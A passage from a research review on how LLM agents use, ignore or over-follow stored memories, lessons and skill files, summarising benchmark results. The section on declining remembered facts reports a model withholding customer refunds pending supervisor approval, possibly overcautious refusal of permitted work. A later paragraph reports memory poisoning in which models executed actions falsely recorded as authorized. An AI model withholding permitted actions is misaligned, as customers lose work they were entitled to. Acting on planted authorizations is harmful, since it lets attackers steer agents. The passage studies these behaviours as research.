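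The table also gives some reason to doubt that agents ignore their lessons. Its percentages imply that Gemini succeeded without lessons but failed with them on at least 84 of the 584 tasks across the four sites. Gemini's success rate was higher with lessons on every site, so even more tasks must have changed from failure to success. In total, the outcome changed on more than a quarter of the tasks. Some of this is surely ordinary variation between runs, but a small difference in the average can hide many individual changes. The comparison between real lessons and filler could hide just as many, because it also uses average success rates.

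### The attribution analysis

The second proposed reason is that models give lessons little weight. Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL's prompt into the system instructions, the lessons, the stored trajectories and the current trajectory, and estimated how much each part influenced the model's output. Their starting point is a score for each connection between two tokens:

score = A × |∂L/∂A|

A is the attention weight, which sets how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a given output a lower probability. The derivative ∂L/∂A measures how much the loss changes when A changes slightly. A connection scores high if its attention weight is large and the loss is sensitive to that weight.

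This calculation takes too much memory for long prompts, so they used an approximation based on token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. For a part of the prompt with n tokens, the score is

(1/n) × Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and ‖ ‖ is the length of the gradient. They cite earlier work in which this measure correlated strongly with the attention-based one.

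In Qwen3 models of five sizes, lessons had low scores in every layer, past trajectories had moderate scores, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. Corrupting the lessons or making them irrelevant hardly changed this pattern. Removing the lessons and leaving only their heading raised the score for that part of the prompt in the early layers. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model is using any content.

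A low score is also weak evidence that a lesson went unused, because Zhao and colleagues measured only the prompt just before the agent's final action. In the export example, the lesson would matter when the agent decides to press Apply. By the final step, that action and its result are already in the current trajectory, so the score would attribute the lesson's influence to the trajectory. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, a follow-up by largely the same group (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose when to consult their memory. On household tasks they did so mostly at the first step, which suggests that the timing of the measurement matters. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes a related problem with robots, where an unclear reading at one moment doesn't rule out the use of memory because the robot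 may commit to a course of action later.

### Tasks that need no memory

The last proposed reason is that models can already do some of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With its memory intact, ExpeL answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one set and 48 on the other. With damaged trajectories or lessons, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. Damaging the trajectories made as little difference as damaging the lessons, which fits with the model relying on what it already knew.

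The follow-up supports the same conclusion. When agents could choose whether to consult ReasoningBank on household tasks, Qwen3-32B did so 2.17 times per task and GPT-5.2 never did. But GPT-5.2 also lost 28 points in G-Memory when its trajectories were shuffled. A model may need little stored experience and still do badly when the harness loads a damaged version of it.

### Lessons that successors do use

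Dong and colleagues' 182 cases showed that an agent's behavior can change a lot without affecting its success. To show that agents ignore lessons, an experimenter would therefore have to compare their actions as well as their results.

In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned goal and kept notes on what they learned. The experimenters then erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files and compared that agent with an intact copy on four tasks, running each task five times for an hour. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard. Without those notes, it built an average of two towers, while the intact copy built six. The island starts with enough blocks for exactly two towers. The agent's scores on the other three tasks didn't change.

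A second agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the experimenters erased this belief. The mere presence of text can't explain such selective effects. However, Cloos and colleagues chose which agents to edit, and they erased the information from both the log of past events and the general notes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of condensed experience.

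Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, tested lessons for robot control. GPT-6-Astra practiced each task in up to 15 training scenes and rewrote a text memory of at most 32 kilobytes after each scene. On 510 test scenes, the finished memory raised success from 46.7% to 81.7%, and on high-precision tasks from 11.3% to 82.5%. Both conditions included a short description of the task's stages, so the gain came from adding the lessons. The study had no placebo memory of irrelevant text, but such text is very unlikely to produce a gain of 35 points. Unlike general advice, these lessons covered one task each and included commands the robot had tried, with their outcomes.

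### What reconciles the findings

A lesson can change what a successor does only if it adds something the model lacks and the new task needs. That would explain why curated skills and the robot lessons help so much, while advice to search carefully does not. The similarity between the old and new tasks matters too. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same stored trajectory in different forms on 2,391 web and app tasks. One was a general summary written before the new task was known. Another was a note written for the new task, which described the procedure, when to reuse it, which values to look up again and what to check. The table shows gains over no memory, in percentage points, by how many details (such as names, dates and files) differed from the original task.

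| Form of the memory | No change in details | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | +26.9 | +19.3 | +9.7 | +2.2 |
| General summary | +18.2 | +15.6 | +10.2 | +5.3 |
| Note for the new task | +29.6 | +28.6 | +24.5 | +20.1 |

Agents given the full trajectory did better than those given the general summary when the tasks were alike, but worse when many details differed. When the changes between tasks were large, agents with the full trajectory used an outdated value on 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the tailored note. Agents with the note did best throughout, although its writer had the advantage of seeing the new task.

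Results from other settings fit this pattern. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave a coding agent memories from different kinds of programming tasks. The agent solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with trajectories and 56.0% with general insights. It solved only about 13 more of the 491 tasks with insights than with trajectories, but trajectories clearly had no advantage. In *S3Gym* (2026), summaries beat the full history on average in three games (Nullify, Tetris and Trust) and worked best when experience could be reduced to a stable rule.

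The ReasoningBank result is harder to reconcile. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four sites, which suggests they were not too vague to help, yet filler worked as well as the lessons did. The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues found some effect of content on other tasks. When they emptied the lessons that ReasoningBank agents had asked for, scores fell in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.2 points.

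But chance may explain part of that. In a G-Memory comparison from the same experiment, agents consulted their memory on at most 4% of shopping tasks, yet emptying what they retrieved lowered the score by 6 points. At most 4 of those points can be a direct effect, so the rest probably reflects variation between runs.

A more decisive test would replace a lesson with an equally specific one that leads to a different action, such as "press Export before Apply", and count how often successors follow it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* reports a test of this kind on robots. When the experimenters swapped a robot's stored history for one from an episode with the opposite target, its behavior shifted toward that target, which was wrong for the task.

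## How often successors ignore, misread or override what they load

An average success rate doesn't show what a successor did with a stored item, but the record of a single run often does. In the order-export example, the successor has to press Apply before Export. Suppose it exports an empty file even though its store contains that advice. There are five possible explanations, and each requires different evidence:

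| What went wrong | In the export example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | The search returns notes about discounts | Contents of the store and search results |
| Retrieved but not opened | The agent gets the name `order-export` in a list but doesn't open the file | The list, and a log of opened files |
| Opened but unused | The agent reads the file and presses Export straight away | The full prompt and every action |
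| Misread | The agent presses Apply in the wrong panel | The same, compared with the wording of the file |
| Understood and set aside | The agent mentions the step but skips it because Apply would clear a form | The same, plus the agent's messages or reasoning |

An agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, so deliberate choices are the hardest to identify. Some terms also cover several of these failures at once. *MemArbiter* (2026) defines a "memory-action gap" as the failure of stored, accessible information to guide an agent's action, whether or not that information reached the prompt.

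An agent's description of its work can't replace a log of its actions. While developing a benchmark of skill use, Han, Xu and colleagues (*Skill-Use*, 2026) found that their automated judges credited models for steps the models had described but never carried out. The researchers then restricted the judges of finished files to those files alone, and text searches to the logged tool calls.

### Finding and opening skill files

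Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested how much skills help when agents have to find and choose them. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and 34,198 public skills, and ran each task three times per setting. The table shows success rates and, in parentheses, the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one skill.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
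|---|---|---|---|
| Told to load the task's own skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Free to open the task's own skills | 51.2% (62%) | 38.9% (86%) | 31.6% (74%) |
| Searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% (44%) | 33.5% (70%) | 26.7% (66%) |
| Searches a collection without them | 38.4% (16%) | 19.8% (38%) | 19.7% (55%) |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Opus gained 20.0 points when it had to load the right skills, but only 4.7 when it had to find them and 3.0 when they weren't in the collection. Even without a search, when the task's skills were the only ones available, Opus opened all of them in only 49% of runs. When Liu and colleagues added other skills to bring the total to five, that share fell to 31% and the success rate to 43.5%. Searching caused further losses because the best method placed only 65.5% of the tasks' own skills in the top five results.

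In one run, an agent had to write code that splits a neural network's calculations across several processors. Its search found two useful skills, but it opened only one. The unopened skill contained a technique for passing gradients between processors, and the agent's code failed when it ran on more than one processor. After the agent had explored the task and combined the two skills into one, its code passed every test.

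Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower with a collection that lacked the right skills than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills misled them, but with 252 runs per setting, these drops could easily be chance, as could Opus's 3.0-point gain.

Opening the right skill doesn't guarantee success, and agents sometimes succeed without doing so. Kimi opened skills much more often than Opus, but telling it to load them all didn't help. BenchFlow's usage figures for SkillsBench v1.1 suggest that newer agents may be less likely to overlook a skill they are given.

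Han and colleagues measured separately whether agents opened a skill and whether they followed it. They wrote 177 tasks for 79 public skills, and scored only requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without reading the skill. The agent started with the skill's name, description and location. In the Claude Code harness, eight models opened the relevant skill in 32% to 97% of runs. After opening it, they each met between 58% and 64% of its requirements. GLM-5.1 opened the skill in 32% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 94%, but both met 63.8% of the requirements after opening it. GLM-5.1's low overall score therefore came mostly from not opening the file.

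Two further tests support this distinction. When Han and colleagues put the whole skill in the initial instructions, agents used it more often but followed it about as well as when they opened it themselves. When the researchers increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, agents more often opened none, but they rarely opened the wrong one. Going from ten to thirty made little further difference.

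Following only part of a skill may be worse than ignoring it. Han and colleagues compared each of 779 runs in which an agent opened a skill with a run of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents that followed the skill poorly completed less of the task than in the paired run, while those that followed it closely completed more. Han and colleagues suggest that an agent can commit to the skill's tools or format and then fail to finish the procedure. But they didn't assign agents to follow a skill well or badly, so the difference might instead reflect skills that were both hard to follow and unsuited to their tasks.

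### MERIT and the ignore rate

A skill has many steps, which makes it hard to say whether an agent used it. A single fact is easier to trace. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, present MERIT, a benchmark that tests whether agents act on facts from earlier sessions. Its tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in sequences of four to six sessions. One sequence could go like this:

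1. A customer and the agent agree on a $40 refund for a damaged lamp, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. This session plants the fact.
2. In a later session, they change the amount to $55. This is the update.
3. In the probe session, the customer asks for the agreed refund without stating the amount. The agent has to call the refund tool with 55.

Other sessions contain tasks that don't depend on memory. An automated leak check confirms that the correct value doesn't appear in the probe's request or the initial database, and the benchmark never uses the same value for two facts in a sequence. In the pilot, agents without memory solved none of the dependent tasks but 83–100% of the independent ones. The agents could therefore do this kind of work but had no other source for the missing facts.

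MERIT also gives credit only for changes the agent makes during the current session. In early trials, some agents issued refunds as soon as they learned the amount, so the later probes appeared to succeed even though the agent did nothing in them. A probe now counts as a success only if the database goes from not meeting the goal to meeting it during that session. In the pilot's 9,940 sessions, 22 probes started with the goal already met, and MERIT scored them as failures.

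Success alone doesn't show whether the agent had the fact, so Mishra and Mishra also define

utilization = U / P

ignore rate = 1 − U / P

P is the number of probe runs in which the loaded memory contained every correct value. U is the number of those runs in which the agent's tool calls also contained every correct value.

Their central result comes from gpt-4.1-mini on tasks with updated facts, using a memory that retrieves past records by embedding similarity. The correct value was present in 55 runs, and the agent used it in 30:

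ignore rate = 1 − 30/55 = 25/55 ≈ 45%

The 45.5% ignore rate has a standard error of √(0.455 × 0.545 / 55) ≈ 0.067, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 59%. The uncertainty may be somewhat larger because some of the runs belong to the same sequence. The published success rates imply that 30 of 60 probes succeeded. The search therefore missed the current value in only about 5 runs, while 25 runs failed even though the value was in the prompt, so better retrieval would do little to reduce the failures. With an earlier version that searched by keywords, the ignore rate was 53%.

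The value-tracing program undercounts use because it searches for exact text and can miss values the agent has reformatted. A person checked 100 runs without knowing the program's labels and agreed with it on 93. In the other seven, the person judged that the agent had used a value the program missed. The reported agreement statistic (Cohen's κ = 0.63) is consistent with the program having marked about 14 of the 100 runs as unused, which would mean about half of those labels were wrong.

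The error is probably smaller in the central result, where the number of successful probes equals the number of traced uses. If the tracing had missed many uses, there should have been more successful probes than traced uses. Still, 45% is best treated as an upper estimate.

"Ignore rate" is also a misleading name, because the 45% includes every run in which the agent failed to act on the current value, even if it had not overlooked that value. The retrieved records often contained both the old value and the new one, with nothing to show which was current. Some agents chose the old value, some averaged the two, and some asked the user.

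Yuan and colleagues found far fewer failures of this kind when a model answered questions about long conversations. Across nine combinations of writing and search methods, they attributed errors to retrieval on 11–46% of questions and to poor use of a relevant record on only 4–8%. With the retrieval failures excluded, the model got about 8–12% of the remaining questions wrong. Competition between old and new values may explain much of the difference from MERIT, although the models and tasks also differed.

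Their results show another way to overestimate how often models ignore memories. They label a memory "ignored" if the answer is the same with and without it, which happened on 7% to 29% of questions. The highest rate came from the combination with the least accurate search, which often gave the model nothing useful.

### Memory type and updated facts

If conflicting values cause many of MERIT's failures, a memory that replaces old values should do better than one that accumulates them. Mishra and Mishra compared retrieval with two alternatives, a summary that a model rewrites after every session and a fact store that overwrites a value when it changes. The table shows success on tasks with updated facts. The figures for gpt-4.1-mini are averages over three sets of runs.

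| Model | Tasks | Retrieval | Summary | Fact store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | Customer support | 70% | 98% | 93% |
| | IT operations | 38% | 80% | 90% |
| | Personal assistance | 37% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | Customer support | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| | IT operations | 45% | 90% | 100% |
| | Personal assistance | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Customer support | 90% | 100% | 100% |
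| | IT operations | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| | Personal assistance | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Customer support | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Summaries beat retrieval by 28 to 44 points on average for the three models tested on all the tasks. Sonnet 5, a newer model, also did worse with retrieval, by 25 points (95% interval: 10 to 40), but Mishra and Mishra tested it only on customer support.

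Retrieval was also the least predictable. On customer support, gpt-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in the three sets of runs. In the pilot, the combination of retrieval and the fact store scored 50–80% on updated facts, compared with 75–100% for the fact store alone, because the search brought the old values back into the prompt.

All four models scored 100% when the prompt included the full transcripts of earlier sessions, probably because the order of events showed which value was current. But on customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded only 60% of the time, even with the full transcripts. Agents tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest.

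*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full conversation, but 77% when it had to rely on notes of up to 300 characters that it rewrote after each session. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information, because its notes no longer mentioned the suburbs. This error is a failure to preserve the fact, not a case of the model ignoring its notes.

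The small length limit on the notes may explain part of the contrast with MERIT, but a larger limit may not be enough for long histories. On 25 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% with about two sessions to 28% with about 48, and it stayed at 28% when Patel allowed 24 times as much text. MERIT's sequences have at most six sessions, so its results don't show that summaries remain reliable over dozens of sessions.

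### Acting on the wrong memory

Pictures make it easier to trace when an agent has the right memory but acts on another. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated online shop in which one product photograph contains a small added object that the page text doesn't mention. In a later session, the agent must return to that product, and the harness gives it five remembered pages, each with its photograph.

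In one run, the agent had to find the product pictured with a yellow ceramic mug, which was in the second of the five photographs. The agent wrote that the mug "matches the description in the first memory image" and opened the first product, which had a yellow ribbon on a vase. In another run, it looked for a green eucalyptus sprig and opened the first product, which had a blue sprig, although the third was correct. In a third run, it looked for a green wool scarf on a chair and chose the first product, which had a green cardigan on a chair, although the second was correct.

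Such errors were common with this model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jiang and colleagues examined every failure in the runs with five shopping sessions. The prompt contained the correct picture in 76% of failures with the benchmark's own memory system and in 98% with the researchers' improved system. In more than 90% of these cases, the agent named the right object and color in its reasoning before it chose the wrong product. The agent therefore understood the request but matched it to the wrong memory, most often the first in the list.

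Labeling the pictures reduced these errors. When each photograph had its own visible tag, such as M1 or M2, and the prompt referred to the tags, success was 11.9 points higher than when all photographs had the same tag and 9.9 points higher than with no tags. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92% of the failures under the benchmark's memory system were retrieval failures, and tags had little effect. The most common kind of failure can therefore differ between models on the same tasks.

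Another experiment shows why the run's record has to include exactly what the model received. A user had sent a photograph of salmon and later asked where the smaller piece was in relation to the main fillet. The search found the right message. With the photograph, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered that the piece was to the right, but with only the message's text, it answered that the piece was on top. The model had not received the picture when it gave the wrong answer, but a log that listed only the retrieved message would make the error look like a misreading.

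Over 173 questions of this and other kinds, the model answered 43.9% correctly when it received the relevant messages with their pictures and 30.1% when it received them without the pictures. Replacing an ordinary search with a perfect one added only 2.3 points, which could be chance. A picture from an unrelated question was no better than none, so the gain came from what the right pictures showed.

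### Declining to act on a remembered fact

In MERIT, Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models on customer-support tasks with updated facts. With full transcripts in the prompt, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 75% of the dependent tasks, while the other four models succeeded on all of them. Opus 4.8 quoted the refund amounts in its replies, but it declined to issue some of the refunds and asked for a supervisor to confirm them. It wrote that the new amount "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which had repeated what the customer said.

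Scoring these runs as forgetting would be a mistake. The amount was in the prompt and the model identified it correctly, but it lacked evidence that anyone with authority had approved the amount. A larger memory or a better search couldn't supply that evidence if no one had recorded an approval. MERIT's formula would still count the amount as ignored, because it never appears in a call to the refund tool. A model that checks for authorization would then seem to have a worse memory than one that pays any amount a customer mentions.

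It isn't clear that Opus was too cautious. A customer who raises an agreed refund over several conversations may be acting honestly or trying to manipulate the agent. Whether the model should pay depends on the company's rules, so a measure of memory can't show which choice was right. The evidence also comes from only one kind of task. If Opus faced 20 dependent tasks, as the pilot's scores imply for the other models, the shortfall was only five runs.

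Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's scores with its own score on full transcripts. This comparison shows when something other than retrieval is limiting the model, but not whether the cause is caution. On tasks that required several facts, gpt-4.1-mini scored 60% with full transcripts because it had trouble combining them. Identifying caution as the cause requires reading the agent's replies or adding another step to the test. For example, a supervisor could approve "the agreed refund" without naming the amount. An agent that had held back only for lack of approval should then pay the right sum, while one that had lost the fact still could not.

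Other models were much less cautious about permissions in their memory. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) gave two models memories that wrongly recorded an action as authorized, and the models carried it out in 99.0% of trials. These models had only the stored memory, whereas Opus could use the transcripts to trace the amount back to the customer, so the difference may come from the information available as well as from the models themselves.

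## When successors follow memories they should have rejected

Successors can also trust a memory too much. Suppose an agent exported February's orders without pressing Apply, and nobody noticed that the file was empty. A successor that needs March's orders finds the record of this run, repeats its steps with the month changed, and exports another empty file. The MERIT agents that acted on outdated amounts made this kind of mistake, and so did the web agents that were distracted from their tasks by condensed lessons.

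### Copying the closest past run

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store past tasks with their outputs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. The paper calls this "experience-following".

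For the hospital agent, input similarity compares the embedding q of the new question with the embedding r of a retrieved one:

input similarity = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

The agent retrieves four records, and the measure uses the highest of the four values. Output similarity is the score a code plagiarism detector gives when comparing the new code with the code stored for the closest question. If the agent answers a question about female patients by changing one word in the stored code for male patients, both similarities will be high.

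This correlation doesn't prove that the agent copied anything, because similar questions usually need similar code. Xiong and colleagues also used running averages over the whole task sequence, and two averages that both rise as the memory store grows will correlate even if the values for individual tasks don't. For the driving agent, their published formula compares the planned path with the correct one, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

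Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by giving the driving agent the same retrieved examples with correct paths in place of the stored ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in its memory had been causing errors in its output. When the agent stored every path it planned, its disadvantage grew over time, which is consistent with errors passing from one stored path to the next.

They then compared ways of deciding what to store, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini:

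| What the agent adds to its initial memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, while the strictest filter worked best on all three tasks. That filter simulates a person checking every output, and few deployed agents have someone to do that. The model-based filter nearly doubled accuracy on the hospital records task, but on the driving task it did worse than storing nothing new.

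Whether deleting bad records helped also depended on how results were judged. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged those results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model judged them.

### Failures that skill files cause

Skill files can mislead successors even when they contain good general advice. Dong and colleagues attributed failures to skills using the paired runs described earlier, all with Claude Opus 4.6. To get many more pairs, they added up to five similar public skills to each benchmark skill. When one run failed and its comparison run passed, they read both trajectories to see how the skill had contributed. They removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the test seemed at fault,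 which reduced 315 candidate failures to 125.

| What the skill led the agent to do | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implement a required element incorrectly | 46 | 36.8% |
| Leave out a required element | 36 | 28.8% |
| Put the output in the wrong place | 24 | 19.2% |
| Work in a software environment that differed from the test's | 13 | 10.4% |
| Spend too long on procedure to produce the output | 4 | 3.2% |
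| Misjudge whether the skill applied to the task | 2 | 1.6% |

Almost all of these skills were on the right topic, but agents often treated their examples and defaults as task requirements. In one task, an agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the examined skill, it left the result as a ratio, so its values were 100 times too small. In the comparison run, it multiplied by 100. Another task required several settings to be adjustable, including the model's parameters. The skill's example covered only the search settings, and the agent left out the model's parameters.

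Only 38 of the 125 failures have a comparison run without a skill. In the other 87, the agent passed with a different skill, so the examined skill was worse than an alternative but not necessarily worse than having no skill. Each comparison also uses only one run per condition, so some differences could be due to chance. An agent that succeeds half the time regardless of the skill would fail the first run and pass the second in a quarter of pairs. Reading the trajectories reduces this problem, but it depends on judgment.

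These counts don't measure how common harm is, but *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) gives an estimate from 199 tasks. An agent attempted each task separately with no skill, with the right skill, and with the wrong skill that looked most relevant. The wrong skill turned a correct answer into an incorrect one on 12 tasks (6%), and only 6 of those failures persisted when the experimenters repeated the runs. In most cases, the wrong skill added cost without changing whether the answer was correct.

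### Whether one error leads to another

A false lesson does more damage if it can outlast its own deletion. An agent follows the lesson, its trajectory enters the store, and a model later writes a new lesson from that trajectory with the same error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They write the probability of one such step as

q × α × η

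where q is the probability that a new lesson's source trajectories include one whose agent had loaded a harmful lesson, α is the probability that the new lesson is then harmful too, and η is the probability that the agent stores it. Deleting the first lesson doesn't remove the trajectories it influenced. But the formula is true by definition, so only experiments can show whether harmful lessons make later ones worse.

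Their controlled experiments test parts of this process. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills with the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

The 20-point difference between the matched skills suggests that the agent acted on their content. However, the agent completed only about one fewer task with the harmful skills than with no skills. Even the 20-point difference amounts to only about six tasks. The exact McNemar test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03 if every task whose outcome changed did so in the same direction, and a higher value otherwise.

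In another controlled experiment, agents used past trajectories to write guidance for each task, then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. In a simulated online shop, the rates were 46.3% and 34.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the differences were smaller, with discarding ahead by 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 points in the shop. Storing the guidance lowered success in both settings with both models, but even correct guidance could have had this effect if it was too specific to its original task or just made the prompt longer.

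Neither experiment tests whether errors pass from one lesson to the next, and the evidence on this is only observational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the success rate was at least five points lower in test runs that retrieved it than in those that didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons written from trajectories in which the agent had loaded a flagged lesson were flagged more often than other lessons. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

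Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error, because both earlier and later lessons about a difficult task tend to appear in failed runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim. They don't report how many lessons each group contained. A direct test would plant a known false rule, delete it after some runs, and count how often it reappears in lessons written from those runs.

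### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Lessons can become harmful even when their sources are correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 53% by the tenth round.

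The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage. GPT-5.4 doesn't solve these puzzles every time, so choosing 19 that it had just solved made some decline likely. In ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written all at once and 55.8% with lessons updated after each puzzle. A second test on 33 puzzles is more convincing, because the choice of puzzles can't explain the drop in accuracy from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten. Accuracy without memory was 58.5%. GPT-5.4 had solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without memory, but after ten rounds of updates it never solved 13 of them.

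To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds after 400 updates.

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Model can add, edit and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Model can only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Model can add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Model can only add lessons and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
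| Correct solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing edits while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points, and hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add gained 20.0. That difference is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that editing did the most damage, especially since each restricted version appears to have been run only once. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so some information was lost when the model first wrote the lessons. Prompt length wasn't the main cause of the damage, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

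Some rewritten lessons turned a detail of one task into general advice. In simulated science experiments, an early lesson was to measure a substance before choosing a box for it. By the tenth round, the memory also contained the advice that the bathroom can be the right room for the final step. Agents followed such lessons. In the simulated shop, one stored procedure led an agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and the agent succeeded more often after the experimenters removed it from memory.

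Stronger models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memories in a coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80%, and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited overall. GLM 5.2 returned to its starting score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where it started.

Rewriting isn't always harmful, though. In the robot experiment by Yao and colleagues, success rose sharply even though the model kept rewriting its lessons. Each memory covered a single task, and the model updated it at most 15 times. In Zhang and colleagues' shop experiment, lessons from 8 examples gave a success rate of 64%, while lessons from 128 examples gave 20%, the same as no memory.

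### Letting the successor check a lesson

Storing only trajectories has drawbacks, because they are long and agents can copy errors from them too. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested WikiTrace, a system that keeps both lessons and trajectories. Each lesson links to the full trajectory behind it and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons and is told to open the source trajectory when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails.

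A language model traced 52% of 355 failures to a lesson or other stored item that the agent had followed. All 355 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. A stored rule said the task was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp, so the agent turned on the lamp and stopped. It also needed to pick up the vase. This requirement was evident in a run the rule was based on, where the task ended only when the agent picked up a pencil.

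Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons but no access to their sources. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. They also separated two effects that an average combines:

gain = P(success with memory | usual failure without it)

regression = P(failure with memory | usual success without it)

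A task counts as usually solved or usually failed based on the majority result of three runs without memory. Regression, the share of usually solved tasks that the agent failed in a later trial, was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. In an average trial, the agent with WikiTrace failed about 13 fewer of the 649 usually solved tasks than with the lessons alone, and solved about 15 more of the 172 usually failed tasks. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a regression of 9.7%, so many failures of this kind are ordinary variation between runs.

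Three language models read the agent's reasoning and actions in 430 runs on household, science and crafting tasks. They classified by majority vote how opening a source run affected what the agent did next. The table illustrates each category with the export task and shows how much higher WikiTrace scored than the lessons alone on the same tasks.

| Effect on the next actions | In the export example | Share of runs | Lead in points |
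|---|---|---|---|
| Revise a lesson | The lesson omits Apply, but the run shows an empty file, so the agent presses Apply | 24% | +8.7 |
| Refine a lesson | The lesson is to set the dates, and the agent finds the right date format in the run | 14% | +6.6 |
| Add a new fact | No lesson covers the limit on rows, and the agent learns it from the run | 4% | +11.8 |
| Confirm the plan | The agent notes that the run supports its plan | 32% | +5.2 |
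| None | The agent doesn't use the run | 19% | +3.1 |

WikiTrace's lead was 8.3 points when the source run changed the agent's plan and 4.4 when it didn't. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent was blocked and looking for a specific fact. However, the agent chose when to open a run, so these groups of tasks may differ in other ways. The classifications are also uncertain, because the three models agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

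Access to the sources may not explain the whole improvement, because the comparison agent also lacked the instruction to check doubtful lessons. Even when WikiTrace agents opened no source run, they outscored the comparison agent and reported using 19–28% fewer lessons. The instruction alone may have made them more selective. Testing an agent with the instruction but no sources would separate the two effects.

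### Why the same agents neglect some memories and over-follow others

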